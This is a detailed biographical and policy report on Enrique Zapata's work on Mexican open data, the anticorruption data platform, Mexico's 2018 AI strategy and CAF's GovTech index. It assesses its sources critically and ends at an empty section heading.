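# Enrique Zapata: from Mexico's digital government to Latin American AI policy

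## Education and government posts in Mexico, 2013 to 2019

Enrique Zapata is a Mexican public official who coordinates work on artificial intelligence and government technology at CAF, the development bank of Latin America and the Caribbean. Before joining the bank in 2019, he worked on digital policy in Mexico for about six years, mostly in the Office of President Enrique Peña Nieto. There he eventually directed the policy on open data, which is government data that agencies publish in reusable formats for anyone to use for free. He also helped lead Mexico's 2018 artificial intelligence strategy and was the first head of the National Digital Platform, which links the data of the country's anticorruption bodies.

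Much of the public record of Zapata's career comes from speaker biographies and a profile by his former school, so some dates are more certain than others.

| Period | Study or post | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| About 2007 to 2012 | North American trade negotiations, Ministry of Economy | His own account |
| 2012 to 2013 | Master of Public Policy, University of Oxford | His school at Oxford |
| From 2013 | Staff of the National Digital Strategy office | A study of autumn 2013 that lists the team |
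| From late 2016 or early 2017 | Director General of Open Data | Dated documents on either side of the change |
| 2018 to 2019 | Head of the National Digital Platform | Speaker biography |
| From May 2019 | CAF | Online staff directory |

### From trade talks to the President's Office

The Open Government Partnership's speaker biography, *Enrique Zapata*, lists a bachelor's degree in international relations from the Universidad Iberoamericana in Mexico City and a Chevening award, the British government's scholarship for study in the United Kingdom. In a March 2018 profile by the Blavatnik School of Government, also titled *Enrique Zapata*, he recalled five years of trade negotiations with North America before he applied to Oxford. He was in the first intake of the school's master's course and studied there from 2012 to the summer of 2013.

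By his own account, Zapata had meant to go back to the ministry, but as his course was ending he met people from Peña Nieto's transition team. They discussed with him a digital delivery unit inside the President's Office, something Mexico had never had, and asked him to join straight after Oxford. *Diagnóstico sobre el Estado de Preparación de Datos Abiertos* (Kaplan and de los Ríos, 2013), a September and October 2013 study of Mexico's readiness for open data, supports this timing by listing him on the unit's team.

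The Org's *Enrique Zapata*, an entry in an online directory of company staff, lists two later degrees that remain unconfirmed: a doctorate in public administration from Mexico's Instituto Nacional de Administración Pública and a master's in data science from the Universidad Católica de Ávila. Neither appears in the Open Government Partnership biography or in the Five Islands AI Conference's shorter *Enrique Zapata*. He may have finished them after the older biography was published.

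### The National Digital Strategy office

The new unit was the Coordinación de Estrategia Digital Nacional, or National Digital Strategy office. According to an OECD assessment of Mexico's digital government, its job was to oversee and coordinate the national digital strategy from the Office of the President. Alejandra Lagunes led the office, and Yolanda Martínez later took over. The 2013 team under Lagunes also included Ania Calderón, who would run open data policy before Zapata did. In its own slides, Estrategia Digital Nacional (2018), the office claimed 94% progress on the strategy's 69 lines of action by September 2018.

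The National Digital Strategy's hold over ministries rested on government programmes and technology rules. The strategy was tied to the National Development Plan for 2013 to 2018 and to a government-wide reform programme with 209 lines of action, so a ministry that carried out the programme was also carrying out much of the digital agenda. The Government of Mexico's *Acuerdo por el que se modifican las políticas y disposiciones para la* Estrategia Digital Nacional amended policies on information technology and security that were first issued in May 2014, along with an administrative manual of general application.

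None of this reached far outside the federal executive. Kaplan and de los Ríos called Mexico's decentralised government the most significant obstacle to opening data. State and local authorities withheld many kinds of data from both the federal government and the public. States reported only 30% of their spending under Seguro Popular, a large public health insurance programme, and nobody could obtain education data for individual schools. Inside the federal government, the consultants found firm backing from the president but no visible champions in the ministries, whose legal departments resisted. They still judged the foundations solid. The government had taken a very active part in their fieldwork, which may have influenced their judgement, although they described the obstacles bluntly.

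### How the open data policy worked

Mexico issued its first executive decree on open data in 2015. Zapata drafted it and led it through the government, according to *Open data*, a Blavatnik School of Government post by Emma Truswell, an Oxford alumna who then worked at the Open Data Institute in Britain. Truswell wrote the post the week of the decree, which makes it better evidence than a later biography, although her institute was working with Zapata's team. That same week, Zapata joined the first cohort of the institute's Open Data Leaders Network, with officials from Malaysia, Macedonia, Chile, Morocco, Moldova and the United Kingdom.

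In October 2015 Mexico adopted the International Open Data Charter, whose first principle is that data should be "open by default". A guide in the federal gazette, the Diario Oficial de la Federación (2017), set out how agencies should carry out the open data policy. The policy's aims included economic growth, competitiveness and innovation, as well as the more familiar ones of transparency and public participation. The guide also required respect for personal data.

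Agencies listed their datasets in a central catalogue, datos.gob.mx. Each entry had a title and a link to the data, and the portal attached a standard licence called Libre Uso MX. Truswell described the real work as changing the habits of civil servants who had spent decades protecting information and now had to release it. This was probably harder than creating the catalogue. The civil servants worried about national security, privacy and embarrassment over poor data. To address these concerns, the institute and Zapata's team set up "Data Squads" that spent intensive periods inside chosen ministries, teaching skills and arguing for open data.

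### Succeeding Ania Calderón

Calderón was the director for the policy's first three years. The OGP CSO Day's *Ania Calderón* (2015) and the International Open Data Conference's *Ania Calderón* (2016) both list her as General Director of Open Data. She had moved by 13 February 2017. Rumpsa (2017), writing for the non-profit Global Integrity, reported that she had recently become executive director of the Open Data Charter. *Entry for Air Quality / Mexico*, a forum post about a call Zapata held on 25 May 2017 with Calderón, Oscar Montiel and Sergio Araiza, lists him under her old title. He therefore took over between the 2016 conference and that May, most likely around the turn of the year.

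Zapata's role between 2013 and his time as director is less clear. He was on the open data team and drafted the decree, but no dated source gives his rank. According to the Open Government Partnership's page *Ania Calderon*, Calderon led the policy from 2013 to 2016 and opened data in more than 200 public institutions, with a network of over 40 cities. Much of the expansion therefore came before Zapata became director.

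The 2017 forum post and the 2018 Oxford profile both call Zapata General Director of Open Data, so this report uses that title. His Open Government Partnership biography calls him "Chief Data Officer", which looks like an English rendering of the same job. The biography also lists him as a member of the Open Data Charter's advisory board, which would have kept him working with Calderón after she left government.

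### Contracts and earthquake maps

In the Oxford profile, Zapata counted open contracting among his successes. Open contracting means publishing every stage of a public contract, from planning through tender and award to execution, in one standard format so that outsiders can compare contracts and trace spending. Mexico had been exploring the approach with the World Bank since 2014, according to the Open Contracting Partnership (2016), and Peña Nieto had committed to using it for Mexico City's planned new airport.

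The work began with mapping procurement data. Mexico's National Digital Strategy's *ACWG- Open data proposal*, a slide deck for the G20's anticorruption working group, counts 400 datasets across the procurement cycle. The office and its partners then adapted the international Open Contracting Data Standard to Mexican law. Applying the standard required a lot of an agency. According to Abt Associates' *Final Report USAID Mexico Economic Policy Program* (2019), a guide to it for local governments covered more than 300 fields of information.

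In November 2017 the office launched a national platform that published all federal contracts from 1 January of that year in the standard format, with a search page for citizens and tools for developers. This account comes from ITU's *National Open Contracting Platform* (2018), an entry for a United Nations technology prize, which lists the National Digital Strategy office as the responsible body but does not name Zapata. The entry describes what the platform offered but does not report any fraud caught or money saved. Zapata probably directed the data work, alongside the finance and public administration ministries and the civic group Transparencia Mexicana.

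The response to the 2017 earthquakes is easier to link to Zapata. At 1:14 pm on 19 September, a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck central Mexico and trapped many people under buildings in the capital. At 3:08 pm, the General Director of Open Data sent a message to an international network of data organisations, asking for "high quality satellite images" to map the damage. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data's *September 2017 Mexico Earthquake Response* describes what followed. It identifies the sender only by title, but cites an email to "Enrique" at the Mexican government.

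The partnership forwarded the request at 5:02 pm to about 440 people. Within two hours the European Space Agency replied that it had begun the formal steps to activate the International Charter on Space and Major Disasters, under which satellite operators give images to rescue authorities. The charter was activated at 10 pm Mexico City time on the day of the earthquake (3:00 UTC on 20 September). A Chinese satellite consortium asked Zapata's office which areas it needed and supplied data for them. Volunteer mappers at OpenStreetMap México had contacted the office within an hour of the earthquake, and their group grew from 11 people to more than 150 in a few days.

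The partnership was assessing its own usefulness, and it claims "faster activation" of the charter without saying how long activation would otherwise have taken. It also doesn't trace any image to a rescue or a building inspection. Its account does show that the office had the contacts to find imagery within hours, and that Mexico had no standing arrangement for doing so. More than 40 people from government, companies and civil society met afterwards to review the response and concluded that the national emergency committee needed a permanent working group on data and technology.

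### The rankings

Zapata overstated Mexico's results when he told his old school in March 2018, "Today, we are global leaders in all data rankings," though they were strong for a policy about four years old. According to the government's own G20 slides, Mexico ranked first in Latin America and the Caribbean in the Open Data Barometer and the Open Data Inventory, and second in the region in another international comparison. Its best worldwide result was fifth, in the OECD's index of open government data, where it placed second for reuse and impact. In its assessment of Mexico's digital government, the OECD offered narrower praise, saying that Mexico had recognised the strategic value of digitalisation by tying the strategy to public sector reform.

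Zapata was more exact when he discussed a ranking in detail. The Global Open Data Index, run by the non-profit Open Knowledge International, scores governments on whether key datasets are available, current and openly licensed. The organisation opened the preliminary results of the edition published in 2017 to discussion, and Mexico became the first country to agree its submissions with civil society experts. In the forum post on air quality, Zapata and the three others pointed out that the reviewers had marked down a historical dataset even though a live feed had existed since 2016. They added that, in response to the index, the government had since built a second feed covering every monitoring station in the country.

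Zapata and Montiel, who worked at Open Knowledge International, later described the exchange in a joint blog post, where they acknowledged several problems with the data. Reviewers had found the same data on several government sites, sometimes with an unclear licence. Dataset titles followed the language of technical regulations, so ordinary users could not find what they wanted. Some of the data in the index, such as land rights and national laws, belonged to local governments or other authorities, which the federal executive could not force to publish. Kaplan and de los Ríos had described this obstacle in 2013.

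The two sides agreed on six actions:

- to repeat the joint dialogue in future evaluations;
- to extend the open licence to every federal website and online tool;
- to group the index's datasets together on the national portal;
- to link government charts and visualisations to the data behind them;
- to open a simpler section of the portal for non-technical users in August 2018;
- to rename datasets in everyday language.

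Only the grouping of datasets was complete when they wrote. The others were commitments by a government whose term ended that December, and continuity remained a problem afterward. At a meeting described in INDICO Global's *Open Data in Mexico* (2025), Irving Morales, of the federal agency now responsible for digital policy, still cited as a challenge the need for a publication system that lasts beyond a single administration. In September 2025 the government tried again with binding guidelines for the whole federal administration, published in the Diario Oficial de la Federación as the *Acuerdo por el que se expiden los Lineamientos en materia de Datos Abiertos* (2025).

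### The National Digital Platform

Zapata moved from open data to anticorruption for his last post in Mexico. A 2015 constitutional reform created the National Anticorruption System, which coordinates the authorities that prevent, investigate and punish corruption at every level of government, and a 2016 law gave it a data platform. According to his Open Government Partnership biography, he was "elected" the first head of the "National Anticorruption Intelligence Platform" in 2018. The platform's official name is Plataforma Digital Nacional, though the rules define it as an instrument of "institutional intelligence". He was still at the President's Office in March 2018, so he moved later that year.

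The system's coordinating committee approved those rules on 13 September 2018, with only the representative of the Federal Judicial Council voting against. The Diario Oficial de la Federación published them on 23 October in the *Acuerdo mediante el cual el Comité Coordinador del Sistema Nacional Anticorrupción emite* (2018). The rules require federal, state and municipal public bodies to cooperate, and they put the system's Executive Secretariat (SESNA) in charge of running the platform and setting its technical standards. Ricardo Salgado Perrilliat, the technical secretary, signed the order. Zapata's name does not appear in it, and his share in the drafting is unknown.

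The platform connects databases instead of copying them. According to SESNA's *Memoria documental*, it sends each search by an investigator or citizen to the computer systems of the public bodies that hold the data. Those systems return results in a common format, and the platform displays them together. This keeps the data current and the central costs low, but the search omits data from any body that has not built its connection, and Mexico has more than 6,000 bodies to connect.

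Little of this was working when Zapata left for CAF in May 2019, after a year or less in charge. He left behind a legal framework and an early version of the site. In January and February 2019, a subcontractor redesigned the platform's section for officials' declarations of assets and interests. It was working for Abt Associates, which ran an anticorruption programme for the United States aid agency. The subcontractor found that the site was already easy to use. But the national government had yet to produce detailed requirements for how local governments should collect declarations and pass them on, and the committee was still amending the declaration form in September 2019.

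The systems have progressed since then, but very unevenly. In August 2024 SESNA still described four of the six as in pilot and development, and reported that half of the state-level platforms lacked rules compatible with the national platform. By 31 December 2025 it counted the same four as operating, with more than 11.1 million records between them. The figures below come from SESNA's *Informe de Autoevaluación de la Gestión Anual 2025*.

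| System | Contents at the end of 2025 | Bodies connected |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Officials' assets, interests and tax filings | 10,047,621 declarations | 2,280 of 6,412 (35.6%) |
| 2. Officials involved in procurement | 226,063 officials | 2,543 of 6,412 (39.7%) |
| 3. Sanctioned officials and private parties | 17,109 offences by officials; 76 sanctions on private parties | 15 of 33 administrative courts; 1,014 of 3,924 internal control offices |
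| 4. Exchange of information with public auditors | Prototype | Not in operation |
| 5. Public complaints of corruption | Test version awaiting the committee's approval | Not in operation |
| 6. Public contracts | 1,067,380 procurement processes | 421 of 6,412 (6.6%) |

The averages combine very different rates for each level of government. For declarations, 90% of federal bodies had connected, against 30% of state bodies and 35% of municipal ones. For contracts, the federal share was 79%, while the state and municipal shares were both below 3%. Investigators also still lacked a tool promised in the 2018 rules, which made the advanced electronic signature the way to log in. At the end of 2025, SESNA was still negotiating with the tax authority to use the signature for the confidential parts of declarations, where evidence of unexplained wealth is most likely to be.

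## Mexico's 2018 artificial intelligence strategy

In March 2018, while Zapata was running open data policy, the Office of the President launched a five-action plan for artificial intelligence (AI). It was the first national AI strategy in Latin America and, according to Contxto's 2019 trade press article *Fourth Industrial Revolution*, the tenth in the world. The government that launched it left office less than nine months later.

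Most of the evidence about the plan comes from people who led it. The main account is *Mexico* (Zapata and Gomez-Mont, 2020), a policy brief for CAF that also has a version on Apolitical, a website for public servants. Constanza Gomez-Mont heads C Minds, a Mexican organisation that works on AI policy. In its summary, CAF describes the pair as "leaders of the initiative from government and civil society", which is the best evidence for Zapata's role. The Apolitical version doesn't divide the work between named people, so it is unclear how much Zapata did himself.

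### The study behind the plan

Zapata and Gomez-Mont date the work to 2017, when the government decided to start a national conversation about AI and settle which foreign example Mexico should follow. The Mexican and British governments commissioned a study through the United Kingdom's Prosperity Fund. C Minds and the British consultancy Oxford Insights wrote the study, *Towards an AI Strategy in Mexico*, using the views of more than 80 Mexican experts. The OECD lists E. Martinho-Truswell as its first author. She is very probably the Emma Truswell who had worked with Zapata's open data team while at the Open Data Institute.

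The study made recommendations in five areas. The table draws on DataGovHub's *Mexico AI Strategy*, a summary from George Washington University.

| Area | Main recommendations |
|---|---|
| Governance, government and public services | A steering group for AI; an Office for AI to help ministries carry out the strategy |
| Research and development | A national research centre; a map of needs; changes to intellectual property law; a "data sandbox" where researchers and companies could share data |
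| Capacity, skills and education | Training and certificates for civil servants; computational learning in schools; more master's and doctoral programmes |
| Data infrastructure | Continued open data; datasets that represent Mexico; updated privacy laws |
| Ethics and regulation | A review of competition law to reflect the value of data; an ethics council to issue guidelines and quality marks |

The advice on data covered work close to the job Zapata already had. It was for the government to maintain and share the core data that describe the country and its public services, and to consider paying for datasets in priority sectors.

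The study came out after the strategy it was meant to inform. Malta Business Weekly, in an interview with a director at C Minds, dated the study to June 2018, three months after the strategy's launch. Zapata and Gomez-Mont wrote that the recommendations were in place by March, so the government was presumably working from an unpublished version.

### Five actions

As Zapata and Gomez-Mont list them, the actions were:

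1. to create an AI sub-commission led by the Office of the President, with official participation by industry, civil society, academia and some local governments;
2. to document how industry used AI and what it needed, a task for the telecommunications industry's chamber, and to identify good practice within government;
3. to open the study's medium- and long-term recommendations to public consultation;
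4. to support Mexico's leadership on AI in international forums, including the OECD and the G20;
5. to promote continuity between administrations by working with all interested parties towards an official national AI policy.

The five actions were much narrower than the study. The government adopted the steering group, as the sub-commission, and the mapping of needs. The actions did not include the research centre, the Office for AI, the ethics council or the legal reforms, although the consultation might have led to them. Under the fifth action, the national policy was still to be written, so the government had in substance launched a plan for developing a strategy.

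Some of the planned actions took place. The sub-commission existed by November 2018, when it helped issue rules for government use of AI. Mexico also started a United Nations working group with 34 participating countries, and led the emerging technologies group in a network of digital government officials from Latin America and the Caribbean. The Apolitical article gives no findings from the industry exercise. DataGovHub records that the government did not consult the public on its strategy, while the OECD credits a consultation to the coalition that the government helped found. Both accounts may be right, since the coalition was a separate body.

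### Rules for government systems

The government published two instruments for federal agencies in November 2018, its last month in power. The OECD's *Principles and Impact Analysis Guide for the Development and Use of Systems*, an entry in a database of AI policies, lists the National Digital Strategy office, the sub-commission and the ministry for the civil service as responsible. Zapata moved to the anticorruption platform sometime that year, so he may have left before the texts were finished.

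One instrument of the strategy was a set of 14 general principles. According to OECD/CAF's *The Strategic and Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2022), a review of 17 governments in the region, no other country in the region had published such principles earlier. Agencies were to explain to users how a system reaches its decisions and what risks it carries, reduce discriminatory bias in their data, build consent into the design, and settle who was responsible for what. People were to have a way to appeal to a human who could correct the result.

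The other was an impact analysis guide, which Zapata and Gomez-Mont call a risk assessment tool. Its drafters followed Canada's directive on automated decision-making and the questionnaire that goes with it. An agency planning an AI system answered questions on five subjects:

- the use and management of data;
- the process;
- the system's autonomy and functions;
- its impact on individuals, companies and society;
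- its impact on government operations.

Each question produced a score. A multiplier then raised the score according to how many areas the effect touched, such as people's physical or mental condition, compliance with regulations, or reputation. The results gave the agency a score for each subject and an overall impact level from 1 to 4, and each level came with its own duties. A system reached level 4 if two or more subjects, including its social and economic scope, scored high or very high. OECD/CAF list these duties for that level:

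| Stage | What the agency had to do at level 4 |
|---|---|
| Before use | Register the system with the Digital Government Unit; report ethical concerns, risks and possible unplanned uses; set aside resources to study its impact |
| During use | Test robustness, reliability and integrity every quarter; publish information about the training data and the design method; describe the model and its expected impact to the public |
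| After use began | Give users a clear and timely explanation of how and why the system reached a decision; publish figures on effectiveness and efficiency every six months |

These duties are demanding, since an agency whose system had refused someone a benefit would have owed that person an explanation of the variables and logic behind the refusal. But the OECD's database classes the instruments as self-regulation, the category for codes of conduct and guidelines, and records no budget or evaluation for them. OECD/CAF could not tell whether the next government supported the guide.

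Zapata and Gomez-Mont credited the government's actions with laying "the legal bases" for governing AI in public bodies. That claim is too strong because the guidelines had no enforcement mechanism, though a later government could have made them binding with little extra drafting. Even so, Uruguay was the only other country in the region to have issued anything comparable by 2022.

### IA2030Mx

The government knew that an election was coming and hoped that a coalition outside the state would help its AI work continue. IA2030Mx began in 2018 as a partnership of public bodies, companies, universities and civil society groups. Zapata and Gomez-Mont count 10 founding institutions and more than 110 members by 2020, while the OECD database entry *Mexican National AI Agenda* lists nine founders. The coalition was meant to coordinate its members' efforts, speak for them on AI and keep up pressure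 for action.

The coalition held its national consultation early on. At the end of 2019 it began writing recommendations for a national strategy, in six working groups chaired by C Minds. Five covered mostly the same topics as the 2018 study: ethics; governance and public services; research and development; skills and education; and data, digital infrastructure and cybersecurity. The sixth dealt with Mexicans abroad. The coalition published the recommendations as the *Agenda Nacional Mexicana de Inteligencia Artificial* in September 2020.

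It is unclear whether the agenda was ever government policy. Mexico submitted it to the OECD's database, but OECD/CAF could not establish whether the government had adopted it. The database lists the agenda as active, with the coalition and the Ministry of Economy jointly responsible for it. Its listed spending is €120,000 a year, which would cover a small secretariat but not a research centre. The entry also mentions an evaluation, whose results are not public. The objectives it lists are almost word for word the five actions of March 2018, so the coalition did carry the plan forward, at least on paper.

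### The case Zapata and Gomez-Mont made

In their 2020 paper, Zapata and Gomez-Mont argued that AI would affect nearly every area of life within five to ten years, and that governments had not yet answered basic questions about it. They asked where the data would come from and what biases it would carry, how large technology companies should treat personal data across borders, and how countries could protect human rights while seeking a share of an economic gain they put at nearly $16 trillion by 2030. They also wrote that 19% of jobs in Mexico, or 9.8 million, might be exposed to automation over the next 15 years.

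As an illustration, they wrote that states in parts of Asia control how developers design and deploy AI, while North America leaves the matter mostly to companies. Europe was forming a mixed approach, with strong state regulation that large and small firms put into practice. They wrote that Latin America, Africa and Southeast Asia had not chosen an approach, and that their countries would either lead or come under someone else's with little or no say.

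The sketch is very broad and fits Mexico's experience poorly. Mexico took its impact guide from Canada, which the sketch classes as hands-off. The paper also never states which model Mexico chose, although the purpose of the 2017 exercise was to find one to follow.

Their five recommendations for other governments were more practical:

- Measure where the government and the wider AI sector stand before making a plan.
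- Form partnerships across sectors and keep channels for participation open.
- Involve other branches and levels of government, so that the work keeps its momentum.
- Keep human rights and a fair distribution of benefits at the centre.
- Secure public and private funding.

Mexico had done the first two reasonably well. The third and fifth read more like lessons from what went wrong. The President's Office had led the strategy, with some local governments in the sub-commission but no stated role for Congress. None of the five actions came with funding.

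Zapata and Gomez-Mont acknowledged that much of the government's digital work "took a halt" after the administration changed. They argued that the halt should not overshadow the country's progress, because Mexico had been the first in Latin America to develop an AI strategy, was one of few countries in the world with an official roadmap, and had a coalition that was "stronger than ever". They offered the Mexican case as a blueprint.

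### Testing the claim

Zapata and Gomez-Mont were judging their own work. Zapata had helped lead the strategy in government, and Gomez-Mont's organisation had co-written the study, co-founded the coalition and chaired its working groups. They disclosed their roles, but there is little outside confirmation. Even the OECD/CAF description of the strategy cites their policy brief as a source, so it adds little independent support for what the plan contained.

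The OECD/CAF reviewers were more critical where they made their own inquiries. They could not examine the strategy because it "is not publicly available", and they left Mexico out of their comparison of national action plans. They asked the government whether the strategy was still in force but got no clarification. Overall, they found that Mexico showed solid commitment and had once been a regional leader, but now seemed unclear about its priorities. CAF co-produced this review while Zapata worked there, though he is not among the CAF staff thanked in it.

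Mexico's plan lacked a budget, but this was not unusual in the region at the time and does not by itself disqualify the plan as a national strategy. Of the six Latin American strategies that the reviewers could read, only Colombia's had clear funding and a monitoring instrument, and those of Brazil, Peru and Uruguay mostly lacked time frames. García Benítez and Ruvalcaba-Gómez included Mexico's plan among the six strategies they compared on ethics and human rights in *Analysis of National Artificial Intelligence Strategies in Latin America*. The plan's more serious weaknesses were that outsiders could not read it and that no law or standing institution obliged the next government to continue it.

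The next government did not continue the 2018 strategy. An advisory council to Mexico's telecommunications regulator, the IFT, reviewed the actions that the new National Digital Strategy office had announced and found none for designing AI policy. The council credited a 2019 outline of a national strategy to civil society, working with universities, industry and government representatives. In 2026, Castolo Martínez-Del Campo, Niño-Mendoza and Moreno-Brid listed the lack of a comprehensive national strategy and of continuity in digital policy among the country's critical weaknesses. But they found that Mexico stood out in the region for data availability, the field in which Zapata had spent most of his time in government.

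Mexico's international work on AI stopped less abruptly than its domestic work. The Foreign Ministry nominated Mexican experts to the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, from 2020 to 2024. In their closing report, *Hacia una política soberana de inteligencia artificial centrada en derechos humanos* (Ricaurte, Cortés and colleagues, 2024), the experts urged Mexico to create an AI policy, a strategy and an action plan.

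Rankings also suggest that Mexico has lost ground. In Oxford Insights' index of how ready governments are to use AI, Mexico fell from 22nd in 2018 to 68th, according to an undated Wilson Center article that appears to be from 2024. The index covered far fewer countries in its early years, so the fall overstates Mexico's decline. Oxford Insights helped write the 2018 study, so it is unlikely to be biased against the strategy. A separate regional index, the Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial's *México* (2024), placed Mexico sixth with 51.40 points and classed it as an "adopter". Mexico's score for international engagement, which the strategy's fourth action was meant to strengthen, had dropped by 25 points.

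The best reply Zapata and Gomez-Mont could make is that the coalition outlived the government that helped create it, which few government programmes do when a hostile or indifferent successor takes over. The coalition finished its agenda almost two years after the handover, and the OECD's database lists a newer body, the National AI Alliance (ANIA), among those carrying it out. The Wilson Center also found that expert groups were developing policy recommendations while official efforts stalled.

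But a coalition cannot give orders to ministries, and later proposals show how much remained undone. At ANIA's request, UNESCO assessed Mexico's readiness for AI. The recommendations, published by UN Mexico, address the mapping of the AI sector, the legal framework and the design of institutions, all of which the 2018 study had covered. The British embassy, which had backed that study, later called for an AI agency in the Office of the President with the power to coordinate ministries, as reported in Energía Debate's *Propone embajada británica creación de una agencia de inteligencia artificial en México*. The International Science Council (2025) described another proposed agency, with a 14-member board chaired by the president. The coalition usefully kept people involved and ideas under discussion, but for years there was no federal policy for them to contribute to.

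### A new start in 2025 and 2026

Under President Claudia Sheinbaum, who took office in October 2024, digital policy again has a stronger institution, the Agency for Digital Transformation and Telecommunications. The agency's main task is to move in-person government procedures online. The OECD database page *En miras hacia una Estrategia de IA en México* lists its other aims as pooling the government's technical capacity, reducing costs and making the state less dependent on outside technology. It does not list AI among the agency's aims.

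On 29 January 2026 the agency and the science ministry, Secihti, presented ten principles for the ethical use of AI. Secihti's *Principios de Chapultepec* (2026) states that every decision supported by AI must have a human who answers for it, and that agencies should not automate a decision they cannot explain. They should assess a system's social, territorial and environmental effects before and during its use. Other principles concern indigenous languages and national control over strategic technology. In a joint announcement with the agency, Secihti (2026) called the principles a non-binding guide that public bodies, companies and civil society groups may adopt.

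Much of this repeats the principles of November 2018, which the new text does not mention. The new text has no questionnaire, impact levels or testing schedule, so an official assessing a system would get more practical help from the guide left by the previous decade's government. In February 2026 Ruiz Ruiz, a senator from the governing party, proposed a national AI law in *Ley Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2026). The law would supply the statutory basis that the 2018 strategy lacked.

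## Publications on GovTech and public-sector data at CAF

Zapata joined CAF in May 2019, according to The Org, five months after the government he had served left office. In Mexico he had worked on policies that federal agencies were supposed to follow. A development bank can lend to governments, pay for technical advice, publish studies that compare them, and bring their officials together with companies and researchers, but it cannot issue rules to them. In GovTech, CAF also invested directly in start-ups.

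CAF's GovTech budget for 2019 and 2020 was close to $3 million, according to a project database run by the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. That was small for a bank that reports more than $175 billion in project financing since it began operating in 1970. It was enough for studies, pilots and advice, but governments would have to fund any large programme themselves or borrow for it.

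### The post and the team

Carlos Santiso had led CAF's work on digital innovation in government since 2018. He came from the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB), where he had run the division for innovation in citizen services. According to *Carlos Santiso*, a biography from Enap, Brazil's national school of public administration, he was based in Colombia and worked with a team of specialists in Argentina, Brazil, Colombia and Mexico. María Isabel Mejía, a senior member of the team, had been Colombia's vice minister for information technology from 2012 to 2016, according to CAF's *AI Experience* (2021), an event programme with speaker biographies.

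Santiso gave the team three priorities: digital government and public innovation, better regulation with simpler procedures, and transparency and integrity. Zapata had worked on the first and third in Mexico.

Zapata's duties must be inferred from his job titles, which vary. In September 2020, the byline of his *GovTech Startups for Open Governments* listed him as a digital transformation specialist. His Open Government Partnership biography gives his title as "Lead, Data Intelligence and New Technologies", while The Org lists him as coordinator for artificial intelligence and GovTech. The Org applies that title to the whole period since May 2019, although he probably acquired it later. It is unclear which changes were promotions.

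The ITU entry mentions one unnamed coordinator, very probably Zapata, whose main task was to develop and sustain CAF's GovTech programme. The entry lists Mexico as CAF's country, although the bank is headquartered in Caracas, and Santiso's team had a specialist in Mexico.

### The case for GovTech

Zapata set out his argument in CAF's *How GovTech Can Reinvent the State* (2019), four months after he arrived. Governments faced rising demands with tight budgets, and 75% of Latin Americans did not trust their institutions. Social programmes and running costs absorbed most of the money, which left governments unable to keep skilled staff or try new methods. He argued that start-ups offered a way out. An agency could hire an outside firm to handle particular stages of a public service, a practice called "micro-outsourcing", and its spending would also support a young industry.

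He wanted GovTech to change the whole public sector, as financial technology firms had changed banking. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a payments company can win customers one at a time, while a GovTech company depends on public bodies and has little influence over their budgets and purchasing rules. The article also gives no example of a start-up that had improved a public service.

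Santiso and Zapata (2021) wrote in *Ibero-America Backs GovTech Startups* that the company Dasigno had built a platform in Colombia that standardised local authorities' public information and saved more than $30 million. They also cited Citibeats, which analysed people's concerns in Spain during the pandemic so that governments could respond. Another example was OPI Analytics, which worked with Mexico City's digital agency on Tianguis Digital, a purchasing system that shows suppliers upcoming opportunities, moves tenders online and uses algorithms to look for signs of corruption.

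Santiso and Zapata do not explain how the Colombian savings were calculated. Their employer, CAF, had a $2 million programme that bought shares and convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, in start-ups working on problems related to COVID-19. It was therefore urging governments to buy from an industry in which it was investing. Santiso and Zapata disclosed the investments in their article but did not mention that CAF had also supported Mexico City's digital procurement system, probably Tianguis Digital.

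### The GovTech Index 2020

Zapata's largest publication at CAF ranks 16 countries by how well placed they were to use GovTech. He wrote it with Walter Pasquarelli, Eleanor Shearer and chief executive Richard Stirling of Oxford Insights, the consultancy that had co-written the 2018 study for Mexico's AI strategy. CAF's catalogue lists the four authors alphabetically and IDEAS/RePEc, a database of economics publications, lists Zapata first, but neither specifies what each author contributed.

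According to the catalogue's summary of Pasquarelli, Shearer and colleagues' *The GovTech Index 2020* (2020), the authors used 28 indicators to assess seven dimensions. CAF's launch announcement groups the subject into three broader areas. The seven dimensions appear to fit into them as follows:

| Area | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Digital start-ups | Innovation environment; digital environment; industry environment |
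| Government policy | Policy environment; digital government |
| Procurement | Procurement frameworks; procurement culture |

Each country received a score out of 10. Spain came first and Venezuela last, according to CAF (2020).

| Score | Countries |
|---|---|
| 6 or more | Spain 6.6; Portugal 6.2 |
| 5 to 5.9 | Chile 5.3; Brazil 5.2; Mexico 5.2; Uruguay 5.1; Colombia 5.0 |
| 4 to 4.9 | Argentina 4.1; Costa Rica 4.0; Peru 4.0 |
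| 3 to 3.9 | Panama 3.9; Dominican Republic 3.7; Bolivia and Ecuador 3.6 each; Paraguay 3.4 |
| Below 3 | Venezuela 2.3 |

Mexico ranked fifth overall and third in Latin America, behind Chile and Brazil. It scored 5.2, compared with an average of 4.2 for the 14 Latin American countries. The index covers digital government and procurement, so Zapata was partly assessing his own former work, but Mexico's middling score shows no sign of favouritism.

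Mexico's exact rank is much less informative than its distance from the countries at the bottom. The announcement does not give Mexico's scores on the seven dimensions or the weight of each, and the weights could easily change the order. If Mexico had scored, for example, 6.0 on each of the three start-up dimensions and 4.6 on each of the other four, a simple average of the seven would give the published 5.2. Weighting the three areas equally instead would reduce the influence of the start-up scores and give 5.1. That 0.1-point difference is as large as Mexico's lead over Uruguay, and only 0.3 points separated third place from seventh.

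The index measures conditions for GovTech, so a high score does not show that a government bought a start-up's product or that the product worked. CAF was still planning to collect such evidence when it wrote the ITU entry. An observatory due in 2021 would track start-ups' revenue and the jobs they created, and CAF would test ways to calculate what governments gained from working with them.

National scores also don't always reflect what cities are doing. Argentina came eighth, nearly a point behind Colombia, but CAF singled out Buenos Aires, along with Mexico City and São Paulo, for its start-ups and its policies to encourage them. Three smaller Argentine municipalities were using MuniDigital, a system that let residents report problems and file complaints. CAF planned to publish a separate city index in 2021.

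The summary calls the work "the first comprehensive measurement of GovTech ecosystems in the world", and its authors hoped to extend it to other regions. The World Bank soon had its own global index, but it used "GovTech" more broadly, to cover governments' digital institutions and strategies. Its *2020 GovTech Maturity Index Findings* reviewed 198 economies and found that 80 had a public body leading work on GovTech. A country could do well on that measure while buying very little from start-ups.

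### Start-ups and open government commitments

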